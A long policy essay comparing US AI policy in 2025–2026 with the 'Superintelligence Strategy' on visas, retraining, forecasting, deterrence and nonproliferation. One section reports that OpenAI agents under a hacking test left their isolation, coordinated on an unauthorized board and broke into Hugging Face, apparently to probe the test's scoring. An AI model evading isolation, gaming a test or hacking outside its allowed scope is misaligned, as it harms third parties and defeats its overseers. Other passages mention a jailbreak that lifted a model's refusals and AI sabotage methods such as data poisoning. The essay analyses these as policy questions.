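The share of candidates with American master's degrees or doctorates rose, but their number appears to have fallen. If total registrations fell by 40%, from 343,981 the previous year to about 206,000, the number of these candidates fell by about 12%, from roughly 155,000 to 136,000. Their share rose only because registrations for everyone else fell much further. The administration can still fairly claim that the lottery got easier for the people who remained in it. There were about 41 places for every 100 registrations, compared with 25 a year earlier,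 so candidates with American advanced degrees probably won more visas than before.

The big outsourcers also account for only about 23,000 of the roughly 138,000 registrations lost, if both comparisons cover the same two years. The rest of the decline came from other employers, possibly including smaller outsourcing firms.

These figures don't separate AI scientists from other workers, so the 700 payments might include a hundred AI scientists or almost none. They also don't include jobs that companies moved abroad. Research on earlier lotteries found that multinational companies that couldn't get H-1B workers hired more people at their offices in Canada, India and China, so some of the missing workers may be doing the same jobs in those countries.

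It will take longer to learn whether AI researchers are leaving. The main federal survey of what people do after an American doctorate runs every two years and samples about a tenth of these graduates, and those who have moved abroad are less likely to respond. Student numbers come out faster. New international enrollment at American colleges fell by 17% in the fall of 2025, according to the Institute of International Education, but most of those students had made their decisions before Trump announced the fee. Researchers also choose a country mainly for its professional opportunities, and in 2026 American companies still had the strongest models and enormous budgets, so rapidly rising pay could hide the damage from bad visa policy for several years.

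### The case for the fee, and for an exemption

Trump's proclamation argues that companies use H-1B workers to replace Americans at lower pay. IT workers received an average of over 65% of H-1B visas in the five years before the fee, up from 32% in 2003. One study found companies paid H-1B workers in entry-level positions 36% less than ordinary full-time staff. The proclamation also cites unemployment of 6.1% among recent computer science graduates, and reports from Americans who had to train their replacements.

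Part of this complaint is serious. An employer has a lot of power over a worker whose right to stay depends on the job, and outsourcing companies have exploited that. Other parts are weaker. The proclamation cites a 2017 study estimating that without immigration, American computer scientists would have earned 2.6% to 5.1% more in 2001. The same economists also found that immigration raised the industry's output and lowered prices for consumers. One of the unnamed companies the proclamation criticizes had won approval for nearly 1,700 H-1B workers while laying off 2,400 people in Oregon. That description fits Intel. A month earlier, the government had agreed to buy a stake in Intel because it wanted more advanced chip plants, which need specialists.

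More importantly, almost none of the evidence concerns AI scientists. A company that recruits a researcher for $500,000 is not looking for cheap labor, and it probably isn't making an American employee train her as a replacement. The proclamation also says that abuse of the program has made it harder to attract the most highly skilled foreigners. By that reasoning, an exemption for AI scientists would advance Trump's policy.

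The Secretary of Homeland Security could exempt AI scientists from the first fee without waiting for Congress, since the proclamation already allows exceptions for whole industries. The exemption would cost very little. Even if all 700 or so payments had been for AI scientists, waiving them would have cost about $70 million in a year. If 2,000 researchers a year used the exemption for jobs under the cap, they would take less than 2.5% of the places.

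Defining who counts as an AI scientist is the hard part of any exemption from the fee. Exempting "AI companies" would not work, because outsourcing companies would quickly relabel themselves as AI companies. Requiring a relevant PhD and a job that is mostly research would exclude nearly all of the workers the proclamation is aimed at. It would also exclude some excellent engineers without doctorates, including a fair number at the leading AI companies, so officials would need another way for them to qualify, such as a record of important published work.

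Many of these scientists come from China and could be pressured to pass on secrets. The Strategy itself warns that American AI companies employ many people with family in rival countries. The $100,000 fee does not address this risk, because it does not keep out a spy whose employer pays it or one who is already studying in the United States. Screening people for sensitive jobs would address the risk directly and would be compatible with an easier visa.

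This measure rates "reversed" on the scale used for the others. The weighted lottery helps some highly paid researchers, and the courts have so far blocked the worst of the other changes. But the administration has made the system less predictable for AI scientists, and it is still trying to make hiring them much more expensive.

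## Automation, wealth and reliable information

America's AI Action Plan omits visas for foreign AI scientists but includes a section on American workers whose jobs AI may change. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat the same problem as part of political stability. They doubt that retraining will solve it, and suggest a tax on AI services and a share of computing power for every citizen. The federal government has kept to retraining and research, and conditions in the labor market have not yet forced it to consider more drastic measures.

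### Why retraining might be too slow

Hendrycks and colleagues worry mainly about how quickly AI could automate jobs. The Industrial Revolution took decades, and even so it probably left many people out of work for a time. AI could spread to many occupations within a few years, and a one-year retraining course is wasted if AI can do the new job before the course ends. Existing safety nets are also poorly suited to such rapid change, because governments designed them for temporary or local unemployment, when other employers are still hiring.

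Superintelligence Strategy leaves open who would end up with the wealth from automation. If bottlenecks remain, such as the legal requirements for building a factory, people with the few skills AI lacks could earn a great deal. If AI can do nearly everything, most of the gains could go to the owners of data centers. The tax and the computing shares make most sense in the second case.

The tax would be a value-added tax on AI services, with rebates. Hendrycks and colleagues leave its structure for later, but how much it raises depends heavily on that structure. Businesses can normally reclaim value-added tax on what they buy. If a retailer could reclaim the tax on the AI that replaced its call center, the government would collect almost nothing from the replacement. If the retailer couldn't reclaim it, it might avoid the tax by running the AI on its own computers. The tax also wouldn't raise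 much yet. If Americans spent $200 billion a year on AI services, a 10% rate would bring in $20 billion, or about $75 per adult.

### How citizens would control computing power

Under the other proposal, the state would give each person a unique key tied to a portion of the country's computing power. Only that person could activate that portion. A citizen could run AI agents on it, lease it to a company, or leave it switched off.

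In the long run, Superintelligence Strategy prefers giving citizens keys to AI chips over giving them cash, because a government can stop sending checks. Workers have some power over governments and employers today because they can refuse to work, but they would lose that power if nobody needed their labor. The keys are meant to replace it, since companies would need citizens' permission to use the chips. Alaska shows that the worry about cash is reasonable. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half with a veto, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

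The payments would be small at first. If the country had 20 million chips as powerful as an H100 and citizens controlled half of them, about 27 adults would share each chip. At a rent of $2 an hour per chip, each adult would get about $650 a year before electricity and maintenance costs, or a little over two weeks' pay at the federal minimum wage. The shares could replace wages only if computing power became far more plentiful or valuable, as Hendrycks and colleagues think it might.

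The keys also probably wouldn't be much harder to take away than cash. Old chips would need replacing, and a government that wanted to weaken citizens could stop replacing them, cut the power to a data center, or change the software that checks the keys. One person's refusal would have little effect, so key holders would need something like a union to strike, and companies might respond by renting chips abroad.

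Poor citizens would be tempted to sign away their shares for cash. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to people who became very rich. A ban on long leases would help. The scheme would also need checks on renters. Without them, terrorists could assemble a large amount of computing power by renting from thousands of careless key holders, which would undermine the Strategy's own nonproliferation pillar.

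No federal law creates either the tax or the shares. The closest existing policy is probably the "Trump accounts" that Congress created in 2025, which put $1,000 into stock funds for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. They spread ownership a little, but they don't give anyone control over computing power.

### What the Labor Department has set up

In AGORA's copy of the Action Plan, the workforce proposals mostly rely on existing money and programs. In August 2025 the Labor Department encouraged states to spend federal training funds on AI skills, and in February 2026 it issued an 11-page framework for teaching people to use AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor* (2026) notes that grantees don't have to follow either.

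The tax guidance is a note in a guide for employers, where the IRS explains that workers may owe no tax on AI training their employer provides. Bloomberg Law's *IRS Releases Draft 2026 Guide to Fringe Benefits* (2025) reports that the training must maintain or improve skills the employees need in their jobs, and that other job-related education gets similar treatment. This tax break can help an accountant learning to use AI, but it normally doesn't cover training for a different occupation, which the accountant would need if AI took over the job.

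Rapid retraining has progressed further. The Department of Labor (2026) awarded $95.5 million on 20 October to 20 projects in 17 states, nearly twice the $50 million it had first offered. Grants of this kind usually follow a particular event, such as a mass layoff. In its *Training and Employment Guidance Letter No. 15-25* (2026), the department declared that the qualifying event this time was the "broad and accelerating economic transformation driven by AI". Workers can take part even if their layoff was unrelated to AI.

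Projects should normally start helping people within 30 days of a layoff and get them into paid work or paid training within six months of enrollment. The target jobs are mainly in manufacturing, aerospace, energy and construction. The Strategy's reasoning supports this choice, since it says AI might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes.

The grants are small compared with a rough count of the people affected. Employers cited AI in 116,175 announced job cuts from January to August 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in The Western Journal's *It's Not All Doom and Gloom* (2026), though some may have blamed AI to avoid admitting that sales had fallen. At an assumed $10,000 per person, $95.5 million would retrain about 9,500 people, or about 8% of the total. Retraining all of them would cost about $1.2 billion, less than the $1.396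 billion that Govly's *WIOA Dislocated Worker, Adult, and Youth Program Grants for Program Year 2026* (2026) lists for the federal government's main program for laid-off workers. Washington could therefore afford the retraining, but finding these people jobs would be harder.

More money may be available for training people before they lose a job. The vendor blog post *DOL and NSF Launch $224M 'AI-Ready America' Initiative*, from BlueHive, reports up to $224 million for AI training hubs in every state and another $145 million for apprenticeships and workforce programs.

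The research hub has been slower. In April 2026 an official promised it in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page lists 41 founding partners, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Walmart, that have promised data and insights. In Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026), Acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling said the department needs them because "the government does not have the data", and he promised to publish the findings. None appear to have come out yet. It will matter who chose the data behind them, because several partners sell AI and would prefer not to be blamed for unemployment.

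### Who is losing work so far

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company that isn't among the hub's listed partners. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarize the August update to their paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses payroll records for millions of workers through June 2026. They find no economy-wide displacement, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier.

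Since November 2022, employment among these young workers has fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the others. Together these changes produce the 19% gap (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), so about half of it comes from growth in the other occupations, and it doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. Employers have adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people, not by laying workers off, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks and worse at what they learn on the job.

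Economists still dispute whether AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the original finding. The update weakens that explanation, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains when the researchers control for exposure to rate increases. It also remains when they exclude technology firms. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before AI was widely used, and national surveys show smaller gaps. AI is probably part of the cause, though the 19% figure may overstate its effect.

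Researchers at another Stanford group, the Institute for Economic Policy Research, found little effect. They reported in July that unemployment was rising among workers in the most exposed jobs, but no faster than among those in the least exposed, according to The Daily Upside's *What Will Latest Jobs Data Reveal About AI’s Effects on Labor Market?*. Both results can be true because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who never got a first job as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer, and one who takes a job in a café doesn't count as unemployed.

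The new federal grants are mainly for people who have lost a job, but the clearest sign of harm is among those who never found one. Graduates without a first job could turn to the government's general adult training program, but it gives priority to people with low incomes or poor basic skills. The Action Plan did anticipate the problem, since it proposed pilot programs to address changing skill requirements in entry-level jobs.

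### Results that would show retraining isn't enough

The new grants will provide some evidence about the Strategy's warning. The department should compare participants with similar workers in the 33 states that got no grants, because many laid-off workers find jobs without help and a high placement rate alone wouldn't prove much. The warning would look right if participants did no better than those workers, or if many lost their new jobs to AI within two or three years.

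The worst sign in the wider economy would be if experienced workers in many occupations developed a gap like the one for young workers at the same time, through layoffs as well as slower hiring. Vacancies in construction and manufacturing would matter just as much, because if there were several trained applicants for every opening, more training would only change who got the job.

If output grew quickly while workers' share of national income fell year after year, even well-trained people would be missing out on the gains. The problem would no longer be a lack of skills, and the case for the tax or the computing shares would be strong. If the damage stays in entry-level office work and most young people find decent jobs elsewhere, retraining and help with a first job should be enough. Unemployment was 4.1% in August 2026, so the country is still much closer to the second situation.

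### Better forecasts and unbiased models

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to use AI forecasts to inform their decisions, with a public record of each forecaster's accuracy. They think this would help leaders hear unpopular truths, especially in a crisis, and help the public agree on facts. They claimed in 2025 that AI was already about as accurate as the best humans at some kinds of forecasting. That was generous, since top human forecasters still beat the best models that year on ForecastBench, a public test. Models have improved a lot since then.

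A forecasting track record is simple to calculate. A common method scores each forecast as the square of the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A model that gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a useful model should average well below that over hundreds of questions.

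Leaders most need help with questions that rarely come up. A model could be excellent at predicting inflation and still be wrong about whether China will invade Taiwan. If the government rejects a policy, no one can score forecasts of what that policy would have done. The Superintelligence Strategy also suggests that several AIs reaching the same answer would increase trust, but models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

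Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", deals with a different problem, ideological bias. It tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Models should answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty, and developers shouldn't deliberately build in partisan judgments that the user didn't ask for. Contracts should make the supplier pay for removing a model if the government cancels over a breach of these principles. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put the principles into their contracts.

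The order is meant to stop suppliers from slanting what officials read, while the Strategy's proposal is meant to give leaders accurate forecasts. A neutral model can forecast badly, and a model that forecasts well could still fail the order because of how it describes a historical figure. Public track records would improve the order by giving agencies an objective test of truthfulness on questions with a clear outcome. Without such a test, a supplier worried about losing contracts might train its model to avoid predictions the administration dislikes, such as how tariffs will affect prices.

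No public federal program appears to provide AI forecasts with a track record, so this measure is rated "not addressed". Preparation for automation is rated "partly adopted" because retraining has begun, but no fallback is ready if it fails. The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025), a bill listed in AGORA, would have the government forecast AI's effects on jobs, but it doesn't appear to have passed.

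Forecasts of unemployment also need an official figure that people believe, because a forecaster's score won't persuade anyone who doubts the figure behind it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the figure, has had trouble getting responses to its surveys. Axios reports that Trump fired the bureau's commissioner in 2025 after accusing her, without evidence, of rigging the numbers. Her successor, Brett Matsumoto, told senators in 2026 that the public needs to know that science drives its decisions.

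## What Washington did about deterrence and restraint

The Strategy's other two pillars, deterrence and nonproliferation, involve less popular measures than building chip plants or retraining workers. Deterrence requires a government to be ready to sabotage rivals' AI projects and to let those rivals know it. Nonproliferation requires it to limit what American companies sell and publish, to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. On the public record, Washington has done almost nothing about deterrence. It has done more about nonproliferation, mostly by asking companies to cooperate. In the autumn of 2026, it also agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents.

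### Intelligence on foreign AI projects

The Action Plan comes closest to deterrence in its proposal to gather intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. AGORA's copy of the plan assigns this work to the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office. The plan also recommends that the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence regularly compare how far American, rival and hostile security agencies have adopted AI. There is no public evidence that anyone has carried out either recommendation, though such work would leave little public evidence if done well.

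The visible part of Washington's work on deterrence is CAISI's testing of Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. These results are useful to a company choosing a model, but they are little help in judging whether a Chinese laboratory is close to automating AI research, which matters more for deterrence.

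Talking to China may help more. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials think safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing would learn about American projects in the same way. That would be an advantage under the Strategy, which favors this kind of openness between rivals.

In the defense authorization act for 2026, Congress also ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to study systems more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence, and assess rivals' progress. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Its main job is to work out how the Pentagon should adopt and control such systems, and the law does not require it to consider how to stop a rival from building one.

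Intelligence on rival projects rates "partly adopted", because the aim is in writing and the rest is out of view.

### Threats, escalation and inspection

No American official appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage a foreign AI project, and the March 2026 cyber strategy doesn't appear to single out AI projects as targets. The nearest precedent is the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, which showed that Trump would use force against a project he considered intolerable. China could retaliate in ways that Iran couldn't, so Beijing may not learn much from the bombing.

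Washington could have a secret deterrence policy, and Cyber Command could now be preparing the kinds of sabotage that Superintelligence Strategy suggests. Some of these methods are cheap and hard to detect, such as hacking a developer's workplace chat, poisoning training data, or disrupting the software that handles faulty chips. Training often goes wrong by itself, so even the victim might not recognize an attack.

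But preparation alone wouldn't amount to MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, because a threat can't deter a country that doesn't know about it. Outsiders also can't rule out that Washington warned Beijing privately. If it did, American AI companies may not know that the same logic makes their own data centers targets.

The Strategy also proposes that rivals understand the steps of escalation in advance. Its example starts with espionage, then moves to theft of model weights and covert interference with training, and then to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants. The last two steps are physical attacks, followed by large-scale attacks and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Neither Washington nor Beijing has published anything similar.

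Washington and Beijing have discussed related subjects. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to China's account in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The next day Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That goes further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it is still vague, and it wouldn't stop people from approving an AI's decisions without reviewing them. It also concerns how armies use AI, so a country could comply fully while racing to build superintelligence.

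Neither government has announced that it would let the other's inspectors, human or AI, into a data center, and American plans for hardened military facilities suggest a move away from such access. Inspection, public threats and agreed steps of escalation all rate "not addressed".

### Weapons tests that a company can decline

Apart from chip licensing, CAISI's testing is the strongest American measure resembling the Strategy's nonproliferation pillar. The center inherited agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from the Biden administration. New agreements, signed on 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, let officials test models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that developers may hand over versions with some or all safeguards removed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine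 (2026) describes the focus as cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

Trump gave this kind of review more weight on 2 June, when he signed an order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It creates a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before their release. Biden's AI order, which Trump had revoked on his first day back in office 17 months earlier, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. PPC Land (2026) therefore slightly overstates the return to Biden's policy when it describes the new order as completing a full circle.

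Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the June order, which suggests that they didn't expect it to slow them down much. The same report shows that the real restraint came from Anthropic itself, which had already chosen to limit its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners and chose that day to give another 150 organizations access.

CAISI can't stop a release, which matters most for open-weight models. If a test shows that a closed model gives too much help with a nerve agent, the developer can add filters, even after release. Filters do much less for a model whose weights are public. Testing without safeguards is therefore the right test for an open-weight model, but it has to happen before publication, and someone has to act on the result. The 2024 and May 2026 agreements didn't include Meta or Nvidia, which have both published the weights of capable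 models.

Testing for weapons risks rates "partly adopted".

### Open weights, virology and liability

The Action Plan gives decent reasons for supporting open-weight models. Many businesses hold data they can't send to an outside company, and academics often need the weights to do rigorous experiments. The plan has the Commerce Department bring people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. This support doesn't require anyone to publish a model that could help someone make a virus.

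The Strategy would rule out the release of models with expert-level skill in virology. The best closed models may already have that skill. In April 2025, researchers from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and other groups published a test of practical problems that come up in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. A good score doesn't mean that a beginner with the model could produce a dangerous virus, since much of the work is manual. But open-weight models have usually caught up with closed ones within about a year, so a rule written in 2027 could be late.

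No federal rule sets such a limit. One could be narrow enough to leave most of the Action Plan's open-weight policy alone, because ordinary users, such as a dentist's office running a model on its own computers, don't need advice on growing viruses. Developers could also leave the relevant papers out of the training data of models they plan to publish. The stronger objection is that Chinese companies publish weights too, and an American ban wouldn't stop anyone from downloading them. A ban would therefore need Beijing's help, so it would be a natural subject for the new talks. For now, the proposal rates "not addressed".

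On theft of model weights, the June order commits the government to protecting American AI from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", as quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The 2026 defense act requires the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI it buys. Neither sets a minimum standard for every developer with a dangerous model. The order emphasizes adversaries rather than the terrorists and insiders emphasized in the Strategy, but good security would help against all of them. These measures are a fair start, so the proposal rates "partly adopted".

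The Strategy's presumption that developers share responsibility for catastrophic misuse has no federal counterpart, so liability is rated "not addressed". The Justice Department's new task force focuses mainly on people who misuse AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

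### Whether the Genesis Mission is a Manhattan Project

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, which the Strategy warns against using as a model for AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a project in which the government would use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to channel AI chips into a desert compound. Top researchers there would openly pursue a strategic monopoly.

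The Genesis Mission is a program to speed up science. Under the executive order that created it, the Energy Department is to connect the supercomputers and data of its 17 national laboratories, train models on the data, and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and run parts of experiments. The priority fields are advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors, but not AI research itself. The aim is to double the productivity of American research and engineering within a decade, which doesn't suggest a sprint for supremacy.

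It is also structured differently. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all continued their own work. An early round of funding totaled about $320 million, less than 1% of what Meta planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026.

The hardware is more substantial. The department, Nvidia and Oracle have announced a machine called Solstice, with 100,000 Blackwell processors, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. At 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each processor, and the same 90 days and 40% efficiency assumed for the H200s, it could do:

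100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about one and a half times the estimate for Grok 4. The laboratories would have to stop nearly all other work on the machine to train one such model, and by 2026 it wouldn't have been a leading one. Still, a Chinese analyst would notice that the program includes the three laboratories that design and maintain American nuclear weapons. If the department added automated AI research to the list of fields and reserved Solstice for it, the resemblance would be much closer.

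For now, corporate projects are the better match for a Manhattan Project. The Superintelligence Strategy says that several "AI Manhattan Projects" are already underway, funded by some of the world's most powerful corporations. The administration didn't start these projects and hasn't tried to stop them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring software worked.

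The most awkward part for the Strategy is how long it took to identify the source of the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese AI developer, the intrusion could easily have looked like the early steps of an American sabotage campaign. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it was unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

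Trump has argued that federal law enforcement can deal with bad actors who misuse AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). That doesn't fit this incident very well, because no person seems to have wanted the attack. His administration responded with voluntary commitments, a task force and talks with China. By early December they had produced the following:

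| Measure | Announced | Result by early December | Next deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord with six companies | 29 September | A timetable, agreed on 3 December | Auditors by 31 December, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | Leaders named, and a meeting with the six companies | A report, due about 1 February 2027 |
| Justice Department task force | 5 November | A memorandum setting out its aims | None published |
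| US-China incident channel | September | Still under construction in November, with no sign since that it works | None published |
| US-China guardrails on AI | 20 November | No published text | None published |

### The accord and the task force

The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. At the launch, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

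The promises had few public dates attached until officials met the companies on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company is supposed to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring model safety. It should also have announced how it will check that its models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened to Hugging Face. By the end of January, an independent committee of its board should have met to review compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) says the companies "will aim to" hold that meeting, so even this deadline is not firm.

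The companies hire their own auditors, and the published terms don't specify what happens if an auditor finds something alarming. A public company also pays its financial auditor, but the law backs that audit, and executives who lie to the auditor can go to prison. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, but it hadn't done so by early December. If it did, the accord could become the best American safeguard against losing control of AI, a risk the Strategy's nonproliferation pillar also covers.

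Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, a small committee. Its other leaders are the FTC's chairman, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the federal personnel office (Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) notes that it isn't a research laboratory, so it isn't a Manhattan Project.

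Putting the intelligence chief in charge could help with deterrence, since he already oversees the agencies that would detect a dangerous foreign project. But Clayton has described the job mainly as winning. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, and argued that being first would leave America better able to deal with the other risks. By the Strategy's reasoning, trying to be first to superintelligence is the main thing that would provoke an attack.

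Deterrence depends on rivals being able to recognize a bid for superintelligence. The administration's use of "super intelligence" as its new term for AI, which Trump made official on 29 September, makes this harder for Chinese analysts because the term also covers customer service software. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) points out that the term has no new technical definition.

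### Brakes, guardrails and a hotline

Trump's public position on restraint shifted several times in the autumn. On 26 September, the day after his Washington summit with Xi, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). In Shenzhen he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). A day later, back at the White House, he worried that super intelligence "may be too super" and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails".

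These statements can be reconciled, because Trump dislikes rules from an international body but likes deals with another leader. A deal between the two countries with the best AI would matter more than most treaties. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would cover or when the two sides would negotiate them. Before the meeting, The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thought anything like an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

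Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of AI safety talks in Beijing in May, and in September they agreed to set up the incident channel and hold a regular dialogue. As the September summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that it had produced no formal AI agreement, so the channel seems to rest on each government's statement about what the leaders decided. In a November speech, Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were creating, and said each government would use it to notify the other quickly of serious incidents involving its own models (Report, *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта*, 2026).

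Such a channel is close to what the Strategy proposes, since it could keep an accident from being mistaken for sabotage. The countries still have to define an incident and decide who answers the call. The channel won't be much use against AI agents that work in minutes if nobody answers at night.

The hotline will also be only as fast as companies' reporting of breaches. STL.News reports that the Super Intelligence Force will review how companies and agencies report AI breaches, but only under powers the government already has. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a portal in Beijing instead of the Medicare portal, an American official with a working hotline would have had nothing to report on the first day, because OpenAI hadn't yet recorded the breach.

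## Whether competing without deterrence is more dangerous

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would expect a country that competes hard and neglects deterrence to end up less safe. But if deterrence wouldn't have worked, the country loses little by neglecting it. The danger they describe also depends partly on what Chinese leaders believe about American policy, and there is little evidence about those beliefs.

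### The argument in three premises

Their case can be set out like this:

1. Rivals will read a declared drive for AI dominance as a bid for a strategic monopoly.
2. Without agreed limits, or a way to check on each other, rivals who fear a monopoly may act early and on poor information.
3. A strong economy and a strong army don't stop a country's own companies from losing control of AI.

The second premise depends on the first, because Beijing has no reason to attack early if it thinks Washington is mainly trying to sell more chips and software.

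The third premise doesn't depend on China, and the July attack on Hugging Face is decent evidence for it. thezvi thinks developers should probably invest ten times as much in making current models follow instructions, though he expects today's methods to fail on superintelligence anyway. But this premise only shows that a country needs some restraint on its own developers. Fear of Chinese sabotage might restrain them, but a domestic law could too, with much less risk of war.

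### A condition that nobody has to adopt

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a situation the great powers are already approaching, whether or not governments approve of it. If they are right, the United States can't really leave deterrence out, because China can sabotage American data centers whatever policy Washington adopts.

Washington can still neglect the work of maintaining deterrence, such as inspections, agreed steps for escalation, and talks about which actions would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja contrast a well-maintained standoff with a "default regime of unstructured preemption", in which each state has to guess when to strike.

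Upkeep could make an intelligence agency's alarms much more reliable, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 20 out of every 1,000 large AI projects are real bids for a monopoly, and that the agency correctly flags 90% of those but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. It would raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so about five alarms in six would be false. If inspections cut the error rate on harmless projects to 1%, there would be 18 correct alarms and about 10 false ones. More than a third of the alarms would still be false, which makes them a poor basis for bombing anything.

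The main objection to MAIM is that maintaining it could create the danger it is supposed to manage. A 2025 response to the Strategy by Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, a research organization, warned that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and Mazarr repeats the warning in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such critics are really objecting to races to superintelligence in general, which would invite conflict with or without MAIM.

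That reply works only if states would strike even without a doctrine for doing so. In that case, agreed steps make a bad situation more orderly. Otherwise, a public American list of conditions for attacking a data center might encourage Chinese planners to write one too.

So far there is little sign of the default condition. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis by David Abecassis, asks why states aren't already using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, apart from export controls. The public record is consistent with three explanations: states may be doing so secretly, no project may have looked dangerous enough, or governments may not think this way.

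Maintaining deterrence also requires more than talking. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the Strategy doesn't clearly separate its prediction from its advice. A commenter defending the Strategy under their article concedes that the paper could have been clearer. According to the commenter, the advice is that states should keep AI projects vulnerable even as technology makes them easier to hide or protect, for instance by agreeing to keep their computing power centralized. To follow this advice, an American president would have to deliberately leave the country's best data centers vulnerable and defend that decision to voters.

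### Seeing a project, agreeing on a line, and stopping it

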